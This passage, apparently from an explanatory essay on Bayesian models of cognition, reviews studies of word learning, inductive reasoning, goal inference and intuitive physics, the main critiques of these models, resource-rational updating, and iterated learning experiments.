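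To get the hypotheses, Xu and Tenenbaum had the same adults each rate the similarity of about 400 pairs of the objects on a scale from 1 to 9. A standard clustering method then joined the most similar objects into small groups, and repeatedly joined those into larger ones to form a tree. Almost every cluster in the tree became a possible word meaning. For the likelihood, Xu and Tenenbaum kept the formula from the number game but replaced the number of members in a hypothesis with the height of its cluster plus a small constant. The height measures how dissimilar the members are on average.

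The prior for each cluster was proportional to the length of the branch above it, which is long if the cluster is distinct from its neighbors. Dogs as a whole got a prior weight of 0.131, while a slightly smaller cluster of mostly white dogs got 0.023. Because of this difference, three assorted dogs that all have white patches suggest "dog" rather than "whitish dog".

For adults, the model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the average answers. The model extended the word to other dogs too rarely after one example, and to other animals too often after examples of three kinds of dog. Xu and Tenenbaum then multiplied the prior of the three everyday categories (dogs, trucks and peppers) by a factor that they fitted to the data. A factor of 10 raised the correlation to 0.99. This is less impressive than it looks, because the correlation is based on only 12 averages (four kinds of example set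 at three levels) and the factor was chosen to fit them. For children, the correlation was 0.91 without the factor and 0.89 with it.

The ratings were not a fully independent source either, because participants gave them after the word task, under instructions to attend to the same features that had guided their choices there. But the tree stays the same whether a person has seen one example or three, so it cannot by itself produce the sharper choices after three. Xu and Tenenbaum confirmed this with models that worked directly from the similarity ratings. These models and a version of the Bayesian model without the size principle all reproduced the gradual falling-off after one example but failed to narrow it after three Dalmatians.

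Adults strongly expect a new noun to name an everyday category, while preschoolers show little sign of this expectation. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire this bias as they notice how speakers usually name things. They did not test that explanation, and children might also have organized the toys differently from the adults whose ratings produced the tree.

### Which other animals have the property

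If bears have a certain kind of bone, moose probably have it too, and are more likely to have it than salmon. But if bears carry a certain disease, salmon are a better guess than moose, because bears eat salmon. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, account for such reversals with one rule of inference and several priors.

A hypothesis in their models is a complete list of the species that have the property. With four species, there are 2^4 = 16 possible lists. In an illustration with cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys, the prior gives more probability to lists that include both cats or neither, and both primates or neither. If the learner finds out that cheetahs have the property and monkeys do not, four lists remain, with prior probabilities of 0.05 for cheetahs alone, 0.08 for cheetahs and lions, 0.01 for cheetahs and gorillas, and 0.05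 for all three. The lists that include lions have a combined prior probability of 0.13 out of a total of 0.19, so the probability that lions have the property is 68%. For gorillas it is 32%.

With 50 species there are about 10^15 lists, too many for anyone to assign a probability to each by hand. Kemp and Tenenbaum generate the prior from a structure that relates the species to one another and a random process that distributes properties over that structure. They built four such models:

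- For anatomical and genetic properties, the structure is a family tree of species, and close relatives tend to share properties. An algorithm found the tree for 50 animals from people's ratings of 85 features, such as living in water.
- For artifacts buried under American cities, the structure is a map, and neighboring cities tend to have the same artifacts. The map combined sketches that the 20 participants drew after making their judgments.
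- For properties such as having skin tougher than most synthetic fibers, the structure is a line, and everything beyond some point tends to have the property. Positions on the line came from people's ratings of how probable the property was for each animal before they learned anything else.
- For diseases, the structure is a food web, and infection travels from prey to predator. Experimenters taught the participants who eats whom.

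The disease model gives each species a 10% chance of catching the disease from an outside source, and each link a 60% chance of passing it on. In a chain of one prey and one predator, if the prey is infected, the predator has a 64% chance of being infected too (0.6, plus 0.4 × 0.1 for an outside infection). If the predator is infected, the prey has only about a 42% chance of being infected, because the predator may have caught the disease from an outside source. People's judgments showed the same asymmetry when the property was a disease, but not when it was a gene.

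Kemp and Tenenbaum then ran the same inference with a prior meant for something else. The table gives the correlations with people's judgments, as a range where there were several datasets.

| Judgments about | Prior designed for the task | Correlation | Substitute prior | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | Tree | 0.85 to 0.96 | Two-dimensional space | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| Artifacts under cities | Map | 0.73 to 0.82 | Tree | 0.39 to 0.67 |
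| Tough skin, high salaries and similar | Line with a threshold | 0.88 to 0.96 | Same line, neighbors alike | 0.09 to 0.57 |
| Diseases | Food web | 0.80 to 0.83 | Tree | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Genes | Tree | 0.89 to 0.90 | Food web | −0.08 to 0.33 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the same participants judged the same species and only the word "disease" or "gene" changed. A general habit of judging by similarity could not produce both patterns. The evidence that people use a tree for ordinary biology is weaker. The two-dimensional space clearly failed on only one of the five datasets, in which people judged whether all mammals share a property, and it did slightly better than the tree on another.

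Much of the detail in these priors came from people's ratings, sketches and lessons, but Kemp and Tenenbaum chose the kind of structure themselves, based on how each sort of property arises. They used a tree for anatomy because evolution branches, and a food web for infection because many diseases spread through food. People's judgments fit these choices, but this doesn't explain how people learn which structure to use for each sort of property.

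### Reading goals and predicting falls

In the remaining two studies, the researchers stipulated nearly everything. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) studied how observers work out what someone is trying to do. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three possible goals marked A, B and C. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and viewers then rated how likely each goal was.

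The likelihood in this model comes from a theory of how agents plan. Each step has a cost, 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal one, and the alien tries to reach its goal at the lowest total cost. It doesn't always pick the best step. The probability of each step is proportional to e^(β × value), where value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal through that step. With the best-fitting β of 2, a step that adds one unit to the expected cost is about seven times less probable than the best step. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the observed path, which raises the probability of goals for which that path is efficient.

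In some clips the alien walked around a wall on a route that led toward both A and B, and viewers rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, they rated B much lower for the same steps. An alien going to B would have used the gap. The model explains this difference, but a rule that considered only the alien's path, and not the other routes it could have taken, would not.

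Baker and colleagues compared several priors over goals. In the simplest, an alien keeps one goal throughout; in another, it may change its goal after any step; and in a third, it may visit a subgoal on the way. They also tested a shortcut that uses only the latest step and takes the goal to be whatever the alien just moved toward. The changing-goal prior matched the ratings best, with a 25% chance of a change after each step. This probability is hard to take literally as a belief about aliens, because it implies that a goal lasts about four steps on average, and many paths ran for more than ten. Baker and colleagues describe it as controlling how quickly the model discounts older evidence, so it could equally reflect viewers who paid most attention to recent movements.

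People also predict what will happen to objects that have no goals, such as when they see at a glance whether a stack of dishes will topple. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that the mind contains something like a video game's physics engine, the program that computes how simulated objects fall and collide. Someone looking at a tower of blocks does not know exactly where every block is or what forces act on it, so the model runs the simulation several times with small random differences. It estimates the probability that the tower will fall as the share of runs in which it does.

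This approximates the posterior predictive, but only roughly when there are few runs. If a tower would fall in 70% of a very large number of runs, an observer who makes five runs and goes with the majority will say "it falls" about 84% of the time. Two people with the same knowledge of physics could therefore disagree about the same tower.

According to *Life and Understanding*, the simulator came from the Open Dynamics Engine, an existing software library for simulating rigid bodies, restricted to elementary rules. The model's prior knowledge is therefore a programmer's version of mechanics plus some uncertainty. Battaglia and colleagues report that a single model fits the data from five different tasks and reproduces several illusions and biases. The illusions matter because a simulator that always found the physically correct answer would not make the same mistakes as people. The researchers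 assumed the engine from the start, so their results do not show whether infants are born with one or build one from watching things fall.

### How much a good fit can establish

The results are most convincing when one part of the model stays fixed while the task changes. The same tree of word meanings predicted how people's choices would narrow as the examples went from one Dalmatian to three. Changing only the prior, with the same inference rule, reproduced a large shift in judgment between diseases and genes. In both cases, people's answers vary with the data and with background knowledge as the model predicts. This is a substantive finding because many simpler models fail on the same data.

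A match between people's judgments and a computed posterior does not show that anything in the mind computes one. Kemp and Tenenbaum state that they make no claim about mechanism and do not suppose that people consider huge sets of hypotheses. Their own program does not do so either, and estimates the answer from a large random sample. A person who had learned to add half to a film's earnings would match the Bayesian prediction without using a prior. The question is still open even in intuitive physics, where researchers have made the most definite proposal about mechanism. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that people's predictions match noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, but that sufficiently general rules might explain them as well. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people seemed to rely on a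 quick and rather inflexible shortcut.

A good fit also doesn't identify a single prior. In the film example, a learner who assumes a random moment and has a prior with an exponent of 1.7 multiplies the observed value by 1.5. A learner who makes no such assumption and has an exponent of 2.7 does the same, because the second learner's prior includes the factor of 1/T that the first learner has in the likelihood. Predictions about films therefore cannot distinguish the two. Kemp and Tenenbaum had the same difficulty with tough skin and graduates' salaries. Their model with a line and a threshold, a variant with a tree in place of the line, and an earlier non-Bayesian model called SimProb all fitted about equally well. They preferred their own model for reasons unrelated to fit, since it needed less information and belonged to a framework that also covers other tasks.

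## Re-analyses that test whether a good fit shows Bayesian inference

In the study of everyday predictions, the group's median predictions matched the Bayesian curve. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that the medians can match even if each student knows little.

### A crowd in which everyone remembers two cases

*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) describes the rival model, which Mozer and colleagues called MinK. Each simulated person remembers a few cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died. She ignores any case below the value in the question and answers with the smallest one left. If she remembers deaths at 70 and 89, she predicts that a man of 50 will die at 70 and a man of 80 at 89. If no case is left, she adds a fixed percentage to the value in the question.

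With only two remembered cases per person, the simulated crowd matched the students' answers more closely than the Bayesian model did. Different people remember different cases, so their combined answers reflect a distribution that no individual knows. Choosing the smallest remaining case also pulls predictions down, much as the 1/T likelihood does in the Bayesian model. But MinK fitted life spans very poorly when it used a single percentage for all topics, and Mozer and colleagues recommended a separate percentage for life spans. Lewandowsky and colleagues object that knowing which percentage suits which topic is already knowledge of how the quantities are distributed.

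They then tested the two models by having 35 people in Australia and the United States make 20 predictions on each of eight topics. After the first question on a topic, a computer drew each new value at random between zero and the person's previous answer. Under MinK, people should soon settle on one answer and repeat it. The woman who remembers 70 and 89 may start by answering 89, but once the computer draws an age below 70, she answers 70. No later age can exceed 70, so she keeps answering 70. A Bayesian learner who knows the whole distribution would keep giving higher answers to higher values.

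The table shows how much people's answers rose, on average, for each one-unit increase in the value they saw. It covers the last ten questions on a topic.

| Topic | Average rise per unit | People whose answers did not rise (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Film grosses | 0.86 | 1 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.82 | 3 |
| Poem lengths | 0.65 | 3 |
| Cake baking times | 0.22 | 5 |
| Life spans | 0.22 | 9 |
| Film running times | 0.13 | 16 |

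In simulations of MinK, the typical rise was zero on every topic. The small rises for life spans and running times are consistent with the Bayesian model, because a bell-shaped prior gives nearly constant predictions until the observed value approaches the mean. The spread of people's answers was also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to MinK's on four of the six topics, while MinK was slightly closer on poems and life spans.

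In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis complain that this experiment ruled out only a deliberately crude alternative. They suggest that students might simply know that life expectancy is about 75, give that answer for any younger man, and add a few years for older men. Taken literally, this rule also fails. Once someone has answered 75, the computer never again asks about a man over 75, so under the rule she should keep answering 75, but most people did not. A looser version that allows some random variation might still fit the answers.

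A model with a large store of remembered cases might do the same. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a person who retrieves a new sample of only a few cases for each question, then chooses among those above the observed value with weights proportional to 1/T. Their experiment could not distinguish this person from someone who computes the full posterior, but it did rule out reliance on a small set of cases that stays the same across questions.

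### Decisions from one or a few samples

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, propose that people generally act on samples from the posterior. Each sample is one hypothesis, picked at random with a chance equal to its posterior probability. A person who acts on a single sample can be far from the Bayesian answer, but across many people the share who choose each hypothesis approaches its posterior probability.

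Researchers need several answers from each person to tell whether people each draw one hypothesis from the posterior or average over all hypotheses. Suppose the posterior gives 60% to a rule that puts two new objects in category A, and 40% to a rule that puts both in category B. If everyone draws one rule and uses it for both objects, 60% of people answer A twice and 40% answer B twice. If everyone averages over the rules and then chooses separately for each object, with a 60% chance of A each time, 36% answer A twice, 16% answer B twice, and 48% give mixed answers. In both cases, 60% of the group answers A for each object.

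In 2008, Noah Goodman and colleagues compared a Bayesian model with both group averages and individual responses from more than 100 people who had learned two categories and then sorted seven test objects. According to Vul and colleagues, the Bayesian average almost perfectly predicted the share of people who put each object in category A, but it poorly predicted how individuals sorted the full set of seven, even with an allowance for random errors. Each person seemed to have adopted one or a few rules, in proportion to the rules' posterior probabilities. In other studies, one person's repeated guesses had independent errors, as repeated samples would.

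Mozer and colleagues had anticipated this interpretation and rejected it. They wrote that they would have regarded sampling as another form of the Bayesian account if matching the data had required about 20 samples per person, but that two samples made it a different theory. Vul and colleagues reply that two may be the right number, because each sample takes time.

To see why, suppose a person must choose between two options, one with a 90% posterior probability of being correct, and goes with the majority of her samples. If the majority favors the likelier option with probability m, she is right with probability 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m). The last two columns show how many correct decisions she makes in the time it takes to draw 1,000 samples, if carrying out each decision takes as long as drawing 10 or 100 samples.

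| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Correct decisions, quick actions (10) | Correct decisions, slow actions (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 75 | 8.12 |
| 3 | 88% | 68 | 8.52 |
| 5 | 89% | 60 | 8.51 |

Even a perfect calculation would be right only 90% of the time, and a single sample achieves most of that accuracy. Extra samples are worth the time only if acting is slow. In this example, three samples become better than one when an action takes longer than drawing about 27 samples.

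In the example, every mistake is equally bad, which favors small samples. A danger with a posterior probability of 1% will be missing from a single sample 99% of the time, however terrible it would be. Statisticians whom Vul and colleagues cite advise drawing 2,500 samples or more to avoid neglecting rare events. The argument also depends on people being able to draw samples from the right posterior. With only six variables there are more than 3 million possible causal structures, and someone who uses one sample still needs a way to find a good one.

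Different combinations of beliefs and sample sizes can also produce the same group data. If 74% of people choose A over B, they may each have a posterior of 74% for A and draw one sample, or have a posterior of 67% and go with the majority of three. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge the problem more generally, since they could observe neither the prior nor the way people turn a posterior into an answer, and each can compensate for the other.

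### Priors and likelihoods chosen after the results

Sampling is partly a response to the complaint that Bayesian models leave out how the mind works. In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love attacked what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behavior by working out the ideal solution to a problem, with little attention to mental processes or to measurements of the environment. By their standard, the model of film predictions is incomplete, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured the environment but proposed no process by which a student arrives at a prediction. The model of the wandering alien's goals lacks both a process and a measured environment.

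Bowers and Davis also argue that modelers can adjust priors, likelihoods and other assumptions until a model fits. One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as they can to drivers in fog. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it in 2002 with a prior that favors slow speeds. Low contrast makes the visual evidence less precise, so the prior has more influence and the perceived speed drops. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that at high speeds, low contrast can make objects look faster. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli noted that their Bayesian model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds. If a model can fit both the illusion and its reversal by changing the prior, fitting either one is only weak evidence for the model.

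Another example is Dennis Norris's model of reading, which originally set the prior probability of a word to its frequency in the language. People also recognize a word faster if they learned it early in life or have just seen it for 50 milliseconds, and Norris allowed the prior to account for both effects. Norris and colleagues also revised the likelihood, which depends on how readers represent the letters of a word, because the original version could not explain why a glimpse of "talbe" speeds up the recognition of "table". Revising a model is fine, but Norris had written in 2006 that the data had not influenced this one in any way and that its behavior followed entirely from the requirement to make optimal decisions.

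The hardest case to judge is a reasoning puzzle in which people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". The logical answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 2 can break the rule. Many people choose A and 2. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that these are the most informative cards for someone who wants to know whether A and 2 are related, provided that both symbols are rare. Critics replied that an A is not rare among four cards, and that the same model fits 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion follows from such a rule only if the symbols are common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people make different assumptions in the two tasks because those experiments present the rule as a fact, while the card puzzle presents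 it as a conjecture. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation to reconcile results that were already known.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis misdescribe why and how researchers use Bayesian models, and fail to compare the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis had already granted that many non-Bayesian models are just as adjustable. They defended singling out Bayesian models on the grounds that Bayesian modelers often advertise how few free parameters they have, and that models of the ideal solution make fewer predictions, for instance none about how many milliseconds an answer takes. In their answer to the reply, Bowers and Davis (2012) also question the claim that Bayesian models explain why people behave as they do. They suspect that this explanation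 sometimes says only that performance is near optimal.

The dispute is easier to settle for particular models than for the whole approach. The charge that researchers adjusted the prior to fit the data is weak for the predictions about films, whose prior came from public records, but it applies fully to the predictions about time spent on hold, whose prior came from the students' own answers.

### Selected tasks, likelihoods and decision rules

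Even a model with no adjustable parameters may look better than it is if researchers report mainly the tasks on which it succeeds. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, applied a 2011 forerunner of the falling-towers model to balance beams, which involve the same physics of weight, distance and leverage. The model assumes that people know Newton's laws but see the blocks' positions imprecisely. For a wide range of beams, it predicted that people would always give the right answer. Yet children and many adults get such problems wrong, often because they count the weights on each side and ignore the weights' distance from the pivot.

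This result refutes the claim that people apply Newtonian principles to physical problems in general. It leaves open the narrower claim that people simulate towers but use cruder rules for beams. Anyone who defends the narrower claim has to say in advance which problems people will simulate.

Marcus and Davis also re-examined the model of everyday predictions, which assumes that a person's favorite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. In an online collection of favorite passages, they found that most were first or last lines, and that last lines were about twice as common as first lines. A favorite fifth line would then often be the end of a five-line poem. The model also assumes that people hear about a film at a random point in its earnings, but films make most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody heard that it had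 made $10 million. Most films showing at any moment have already earned most of their total, and someone who allowed for this would predict much less than 1.5 times the current figure.

These objections concern the likelihood, which nobody had measured in this study. They count against the conclusion that the students' predictions were optimal. The students could still have been following Bayes' rule with a mistaken idea of when people hear about films, but a modeler who claims this needs separate evidence that they held that idea.

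The rule a model uses to turn beliefs into answers can matter just as much. In a 2012 study by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, people saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and divided $100 between the words they might use to pick out the circle. "Circle" applies to one object and "blue" to two. In the model, speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so they say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third, which closely matched the bets. Marcus and Davis point out that under standard decision theory, speakers should always choose the better word. A listener who expected this would be certain that "blue" meant the blue square. A listener who expected speakers to choose in proportion to specificity, and who initially considered the objects equally likely, would give the blue square a probability of only 60%. The published fit therefore depends on the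 choice rule, and Marcus and Davis suspect that the instruction to divide the money encouraged people to spread their bets.

Goodman and several of the criticized modelers replied in 2015 that such points do not undermine the probabilistic approach as a whole. The sampling account gives them some support on decision rules, because people who act on one sample choose answers in proportion to their probability. If researchers adopted that rule for every task, they could no longer pick a rule for its fit, but in practice they vary it. Of the four studies that Marcus and Davis compare, two used the most probable answer, one used the median and one used proportional choice.

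### Under-reaction in simple urn tasks

Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by telling people the prior and the likelihood outright. In an urn task, a ball comes from one of two urns, and participants know how likely each urn is and what it contains. Gershman, in *Lecture 4*, a set of Harvard slides on the Bayesian brain, describes how to test Bayes' rule with such a task. In logarithms, the rule is a sum, and each term can be given an adjustable weight:

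log odds reported = α × log [P(d | A) / P(d | B)] + β × log [P(A) / P(B)]

A perfect Bayesian gives the prior and the evidence a weight of 1 each (α = β = 1). When Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths fitted these weights to people's answers in 2023, both were below 1. The weight on the prior was close to 1, while the weight on the evidence was clearly too low, so people revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

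For example, suppose urn A has a prior probability of 40%, and blue balls make up 80% of urn A and 20% of urn B. Drawing a blue ball is four times as likely from A as from B, so a blue draw should raise the probability of A to 73%. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the factor of four shrinks to its square root, two, and the probability rises only to 57%.

Resource-rational analysis explains such errors as the best use of limited mental resources. Gershman's version assumes that changing one's mind is costly, and more costly the further the new belief q is from the prior. The learner looks for the q that minimizes

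D[q ‖ posterior] + λ × D[q ‖ prior]

where D[q ‖ p] = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h)] measures how far q is from p, and λ is the price of updating. The solution is

q(h) ∝ P(d | h)^(1/(1+λ)) × P(h)

This is Bayes' rule with a weakened likelihood. If λ is 0, it is the ordinary rule. If λ is 1, the likelihood is replaced by its square root, which gives the 57% in the example.

The penalty for mental effort was added to the model because people under-react, so under-reaction alone can't confirm it. A participant who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but doubts the experimenter, and believes that blue balls make up 67% of urn A and 33% of urn B, would also answer 57%. Hurrying or distracting people could help separate the two explanations, because under-reaction should then grow if effort is the cause. The formula also gives the prior a weight of exactly 1 for every value of λ, but the measured weight was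 slightly below 1.

In other tasks, people make the opposite error and give the prior too little weight. Bowers and Davis describe a blood test that detects 99.5% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. If a patient's prior probability of cancer is 0.5%, a positive result raises it to only 33%. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 doctors, asked about a diagnosis, gave an answer close to the detection rate, as if the prior did not matter. No penalty on updating can produce that answer, because a larger penalty keeps people closer to the prior. The resource-rational approach needs some other limitation to explain the doctors' answers. But if researchers can choose a different limitation for each error, the approach is open to the same complaint as a theory whose priors they can choose freely.

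Brain recordings might restrict these choices. Bowers and Davis see little or no evidence that neurons compute in a Bayesian way, but Gershman describes a 2007 experiment by Tianming Yang and Michael Shadlen that provides some. Monkeys saw four shapes one after another, each of which favored one of two targets by a fixed amount, and then chose a target. Neurons in part of the parietal cortex changed their firing rate in proportion to the log-likelihood ratio of each new shape, by roughly 2.5 spikes per second for every tenfold change in the odds. Bayes' rule requires adding up log-likelihood ratios in this task, though the task is much simpler than weighing thousands of hypotheses about the meaning of a word.

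### Whether approximations can be rational

In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023), the philosopher Arnon Levy argues that even if sampling or effortful updating does describe the mind, Bayesian models would not show people to be rational. In epistemology, a Bayesian holds that beliefs should obey the laws of probability exactly and change exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Levy points out that most current models posit approximations, which can break those laws.

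The physics simulator provides an example. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people sometimes judge it more probable that a tower will fall and its red blocks will land in front of the blue ones than that it will fall at all. The first outcome cannot be more probable, because every case of it is also a case of the second. Defenders of the simulator responded that people may simulate only part of the scene. Levy accepts that this may explain the error, but the judgment is still a fallacy.

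Levy questions even the weaker claim that people are approximately rational. In Levy's view, the word "approximation" normally implies either that somebody deliberately accepts a less exact solution because it takes less computation, or that the method comes very close to the correct solution. A physicist who runs a large random simulation of planetary orbits meets both conditions. The mind usually meets neither. People don't set out to save computation, and the simulation model fits their judgments about towers best with between three and seven runs, far fewer than a physicist would accept. Levy argues that modelers borrow algorithms that are approximations in engineering and then wrongly infer that a mind that runs them is approximating something.

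Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have proposed resource rationality as a more realistic standard for how people should think. Levy replies that this changes the question, because Bayesian epistemology is about what the evidence supports, while making the best use of limited time and memory is about reaching one's goals. The person who decides 75 things correctly from single samples uses her time well, but she has acted on one hypothesis drawn at random when her evidence supported a definite balance of belief between two hypotheses.

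Levy's argument is persuasive about rationality, but it leaves most of the psychological question open. People can approximate a posterior without intending to or deserving praise for it. Evolution or practice could produce a simpler version of a calculation without anyone deciding to simplify it. The requirement that people's answers be close to the posterior is harder to dismiss, because without it almost any set of answers could count as an approximation to some posterior.

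### What would make the claim testable

The claim that people carry out "approximate posterior inference" is testable only if researchers fix the posterior before collecting people's answers. They must take the hypotheses, prior and likelihood from records, instructions, or judgments on another task. They must also specify a procedure, such as drawing samples or updating beliefs subject to a penalty, that gets closer to the posterior with more time or memory. Otherwise, any difference between the answers and the posterior could be called approximation.

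For the tower that falls in 70% of simulations, people who go with the majority of five runs would say "it falls" 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run and 98% for 25 runs. More time or a larger reward for accuracy should therefore lead people to run more simulations and answer more consistently, by an amount that depends on how close the tower's chances are to even. If their answers stayed at 70% regardless, or if the gain was the same for easy and difficult towers, that would be evidence against the sampling account, although a fixed rule with some noise might fit. Researchers should also check each person's answers over several questions, since the crowd with two remembered cases each matched the medians even though no member knew the distribution.

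Researchers can compute the 70% for towers from physics. But no public record lists the right prior for the meaning of a new word or the likely cause of an illness, so researchers can look for it only in people's own judgments.

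## Experiments that measure people's priors

People's judgments reflect both what they expected beforehand and the data they have just seen, so measuring the prior requires separating the two. Public records of film grosses can show what people ought to expect, which may differ from what they actually expect. Researchers can design a task in which the influence of the data fades until mainly the prior is left. They can also work backward from people's answers to the prior that would have produced them, or test which of several candidate priors best predicts the answers.

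### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each person in a chain studies some examples, forms a hypothesis and produces new examples for the next person to learn from. Linguists used the idea to simulate how languages change, since people learn a language from others who also had to learn it.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes chains of learners who each follow Bayes' rule and adopt a single hypothesis sampled from the posterior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever examples the first learner saw.

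Consider two hypotheses with prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. Each learner sees one observation, which points to the previous learner's hypothesis 75% of the time and to the other one 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is 92.3% if the observation points to it and 57.1% if the observation points to hypothesis 2. The chance that a learner adopts hypothesis 1 is therefore:

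- after a learner who held hypothesis 1: 0.75 × 0.923 + 0.25 × 0.571 = 0.835
- after a learner who held hypothesis 2: 0.25 × 0.923 + 0.75 × 0.571 = 0.659

Repeating the calculation gives the probability that each later learner holds hypothesis 1:

| Learner | First learner held hypothesis 1 | First learner held hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 83.5% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 77.5% |
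| 4 | 80.1% | 79.6% |

Both columns approach 80%. In the long run, the share x must stay the same from one generation to the next, so x = 0.835x + 0.659(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8.

The general proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain, learners hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data they produce then have the probability P(d) that appears in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The next learner adopts hypothesis h with probability

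Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h), where the sums run over all possible data d

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. Once the shares match the prior, they no longer change. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the chain reaches the prior from any starting point because the first learner's data enter only once, while the prior influences every generation. Giving each learner more data slows the convergence but doesn't change the end point.

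However, the chain must be able to move between hypotheses. If two languages had no sentences in common and their speakers never made mistakes, every learner would acquire the previous learner's language. The proof also assumes that all learners have the same prior and that they know how the previous learner produced the data.

### When learners pick the best hypothesis

The most delicate assumption is that people sample hypotheses from the posterior distribution. If each learner instead adopted the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, every learner in the example would adopt hypothesis 1, because its probability is still 57% after an observation against it. Its long-run share would then be 100%.

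If each observation is instead 90% reliable, one that points to hypothesis 2 raises the probability of that hypothesis to 69%, so learners always believe what the observation suggests. They are equally likely to switch in either direction, so each hypothesis ends up with half of the learners. The table compares long-run shares for the same prior of 80%.

| What each learner sees | Hypothesis 1 if learners sample | Hypothesis 1 if learners pick the best |
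|---|---|---|
| One observation, 75% reliable | 80% | 100% |
| One observation, 90% reliable | 80% | 50% |
| Three observations, each 75% reliable | 80% | 97% |

With one observation that is 90% reliable, any prior for hypothesis 1 between 50% and 90% leads to the same even split, so the outcome gives almost no information about how strong the prior is. In more realistic cases, Griffiths and Kalish expect learners who pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability to end up mostly near the hypotheses with the highest prior probability. How often they do so depends on the noise and on how similar the hypotheses are. A researcher who sees one hypothesis dominate the end of a chain can conclude that people probably favor it, but must assume that learners sample from the posterior to estimate how strongly.

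The same difficulty affects what linguists can infer from features that all languages share. Such a feature may reflect a bias in learners, but that bias need not be strong. Real learners also hear many speakers rather than one, which weakens the link between the prior and the resulting languages.

### Bars that grow together

Griffiths describes an experiment he ran with Kalish and Stephan Lewandowsky to test whether human chains behave as the theory predicts. The 288 undergraduates who took part formed 32 chains of nine. Each saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. They practiced on 50 pairs of bars and saw the right answer each time. They then set the heights for 50 bars, half of them new, without feedback. These answers became the practice material for the next person in the chain, but no participant knew that their answers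 would be used this way.

The first person in each chain learned one of four rules, with eight chains for each rule: longer bars went with taller ones, longer bars went with shorter ones, the heights followed a U-shaped curve, or the pairs were random. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line, three had settled on a falling line, and one had not settled.

Earlier experiments had found that people learn rising lines fastest and tend to assume them at the outset. The result therefore validates the method more than it reveals a new bias. This validation matters because a method that missed a known bias would be of little use for finding unknown ones. Griffiths also mentions an experiment with categories, in which the kinds of category people learn most easily soon dominated the chains.

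The result of 28 out of 32 doesn't mean that rising lines have a prior probability of 88%. Two of the three chains that ended with a falling line had also begun with one, so the starting material may still have influenced the result after nine people. Each learner also had 50 practice pairs, which is a lot of data to outweigh a prior. The experiment doesn't show that people sample hypotheses, because learners who pick the best hypothesis would also favor rising lines.

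For Griffiths, the main advantage of iterated learning is that the researcher does not have to specify the form of the prior in advance. Nobody had to list the possible curves, whereas Tenenbaum had to list the sets of numbers in the number game. The task still limits what the experiment can reveal, since a chain of bar lengths can only show preferences about how two lengths are related. Researchers have also run iterated learning with language models instead of people.

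### Markov chain Monte Carlo with people

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods for sampling from a complicated probability distribution. A computer takes a long series of random steps, chosen so that it visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. Iterated learning with sampling is an example, because it alternates between drawing a hypothesis to fit the data and drawing data to fit the hypothesis.

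Adam Sanborn and Griffiths built another version in which a person decides whether to take each step. For example, she might see two stick-figure animals and choose the one that looks more like a giraffe. The computer keeps the chosen figure, pairs it with a variation and asks again. Suppose figure A is three times as probable as figure B in her idea of a giraffe. If she chooses A over B three times out of four, then in the long run A will be the kept figure three times as often as B. Over many choices, the kept figures show what she thinks giraffes look like, including how much they vary.

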